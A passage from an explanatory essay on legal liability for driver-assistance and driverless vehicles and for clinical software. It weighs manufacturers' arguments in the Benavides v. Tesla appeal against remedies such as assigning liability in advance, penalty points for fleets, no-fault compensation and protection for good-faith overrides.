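Manufacturers argue that they should not pay for other people's recklessness. Tesla told Fortune (2025) that a distracted driver had caused the Key Largo crash. In U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Benavides v. Tesla Inc. Eleventh Circuit* (2026), business groups cite a Florida ruling that manufacturers do not have to pay for every injury involving their products. They argue that:

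- McGee overrode every safety feature, and no car sold in 2019 could have prevented the crash.
- Someone who is steering and accelerating does not expect the car to take back control.
- Braking for hazards outside the lane would have caused more false braking.
- Huge awards will make companies abandon features that save lives.

The point about false braking is serious, because needless hard stops can also kill. The claim that McGee overrode every safety feature conflicts with Marquette Law School's account of the trial evidence, in which steering, warnings and emergency braking remained on. Two of the features the plaintiffs wanted already existed in 2019. Since 2017, Cadillac had been selling a car that watched the driver's face with a camera and allowed hands-free driving only on mapped highways. Still, McGee could also have dropped his phone while driving that car by hand.

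The argument about innovation applies better to the punitive damages than to the compensation. A company that pays for its share of the harm has a reason to add safeguards that cost less than the harm they prevent. An unpredictable award several times larger could make the company drop a feature that does more good than harm. A Florida bill that died in committee in March 2026 would have limited manufacturers' liability for driver assistance and allowed punitive damages only in narrow circumstances.

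### Remedies

One remedy is to make a company answerable in advance for its vehicles' driving, as Britain does with the authorised self-driving entity. The law firm Ashfords notes that the 2024 act can also impose criminal liability when false safety information results in death or serious injury. Koopman's *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* proposes penalty points for driverless fleets. He argues that a human driver who illegally passed school buses dozens of times would probably have lost their licence. Points would let a state suspend a fleet, or keep it away from school buses, before anyone died.

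No-fault compensation pays victims without a long dispute about blame. Under a British act of 2018, the insurer compensates people hurt in an accident that an automated vehicle causes while driving itself, and can then recover the money from whoever was responsible. New Zealand has a broader public scheme that covers most injuries, including those from medical treatment, and in return largely bars people from suing for compensation. A patient there does not have to prove whether the doctor or the software was at fault. But a company that never pays has less reason to fix its product, so such a scheme needs a regulator who investigates deaths and can make the company pay for them.

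The third remedy is to protect people who override in good faith. A law could make the company's insurer pay for any damage when a trained first responder moves a driverless car at low speed to clear a road, unless the responder was reckless. This would remove a British firefighter's reason to hesitate, and anyone she hit would still be compensated. A driver who floors the accelerator on a residential street would get no protection.

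Hospitals need a narrower rule, because many overrides of accurate software do harm. The law could protect a clinician who examined the patient, considered the software's known error rate and wrote down a reason for the decision. Mock jurors were more lenient towards radiologists who had looked twice, and were also more lenient when they themselves knew how often the software was wrong. The same protection should apply to a clinician who takes those steps and follows the software, since protecting only overrides would encourage too many of them.
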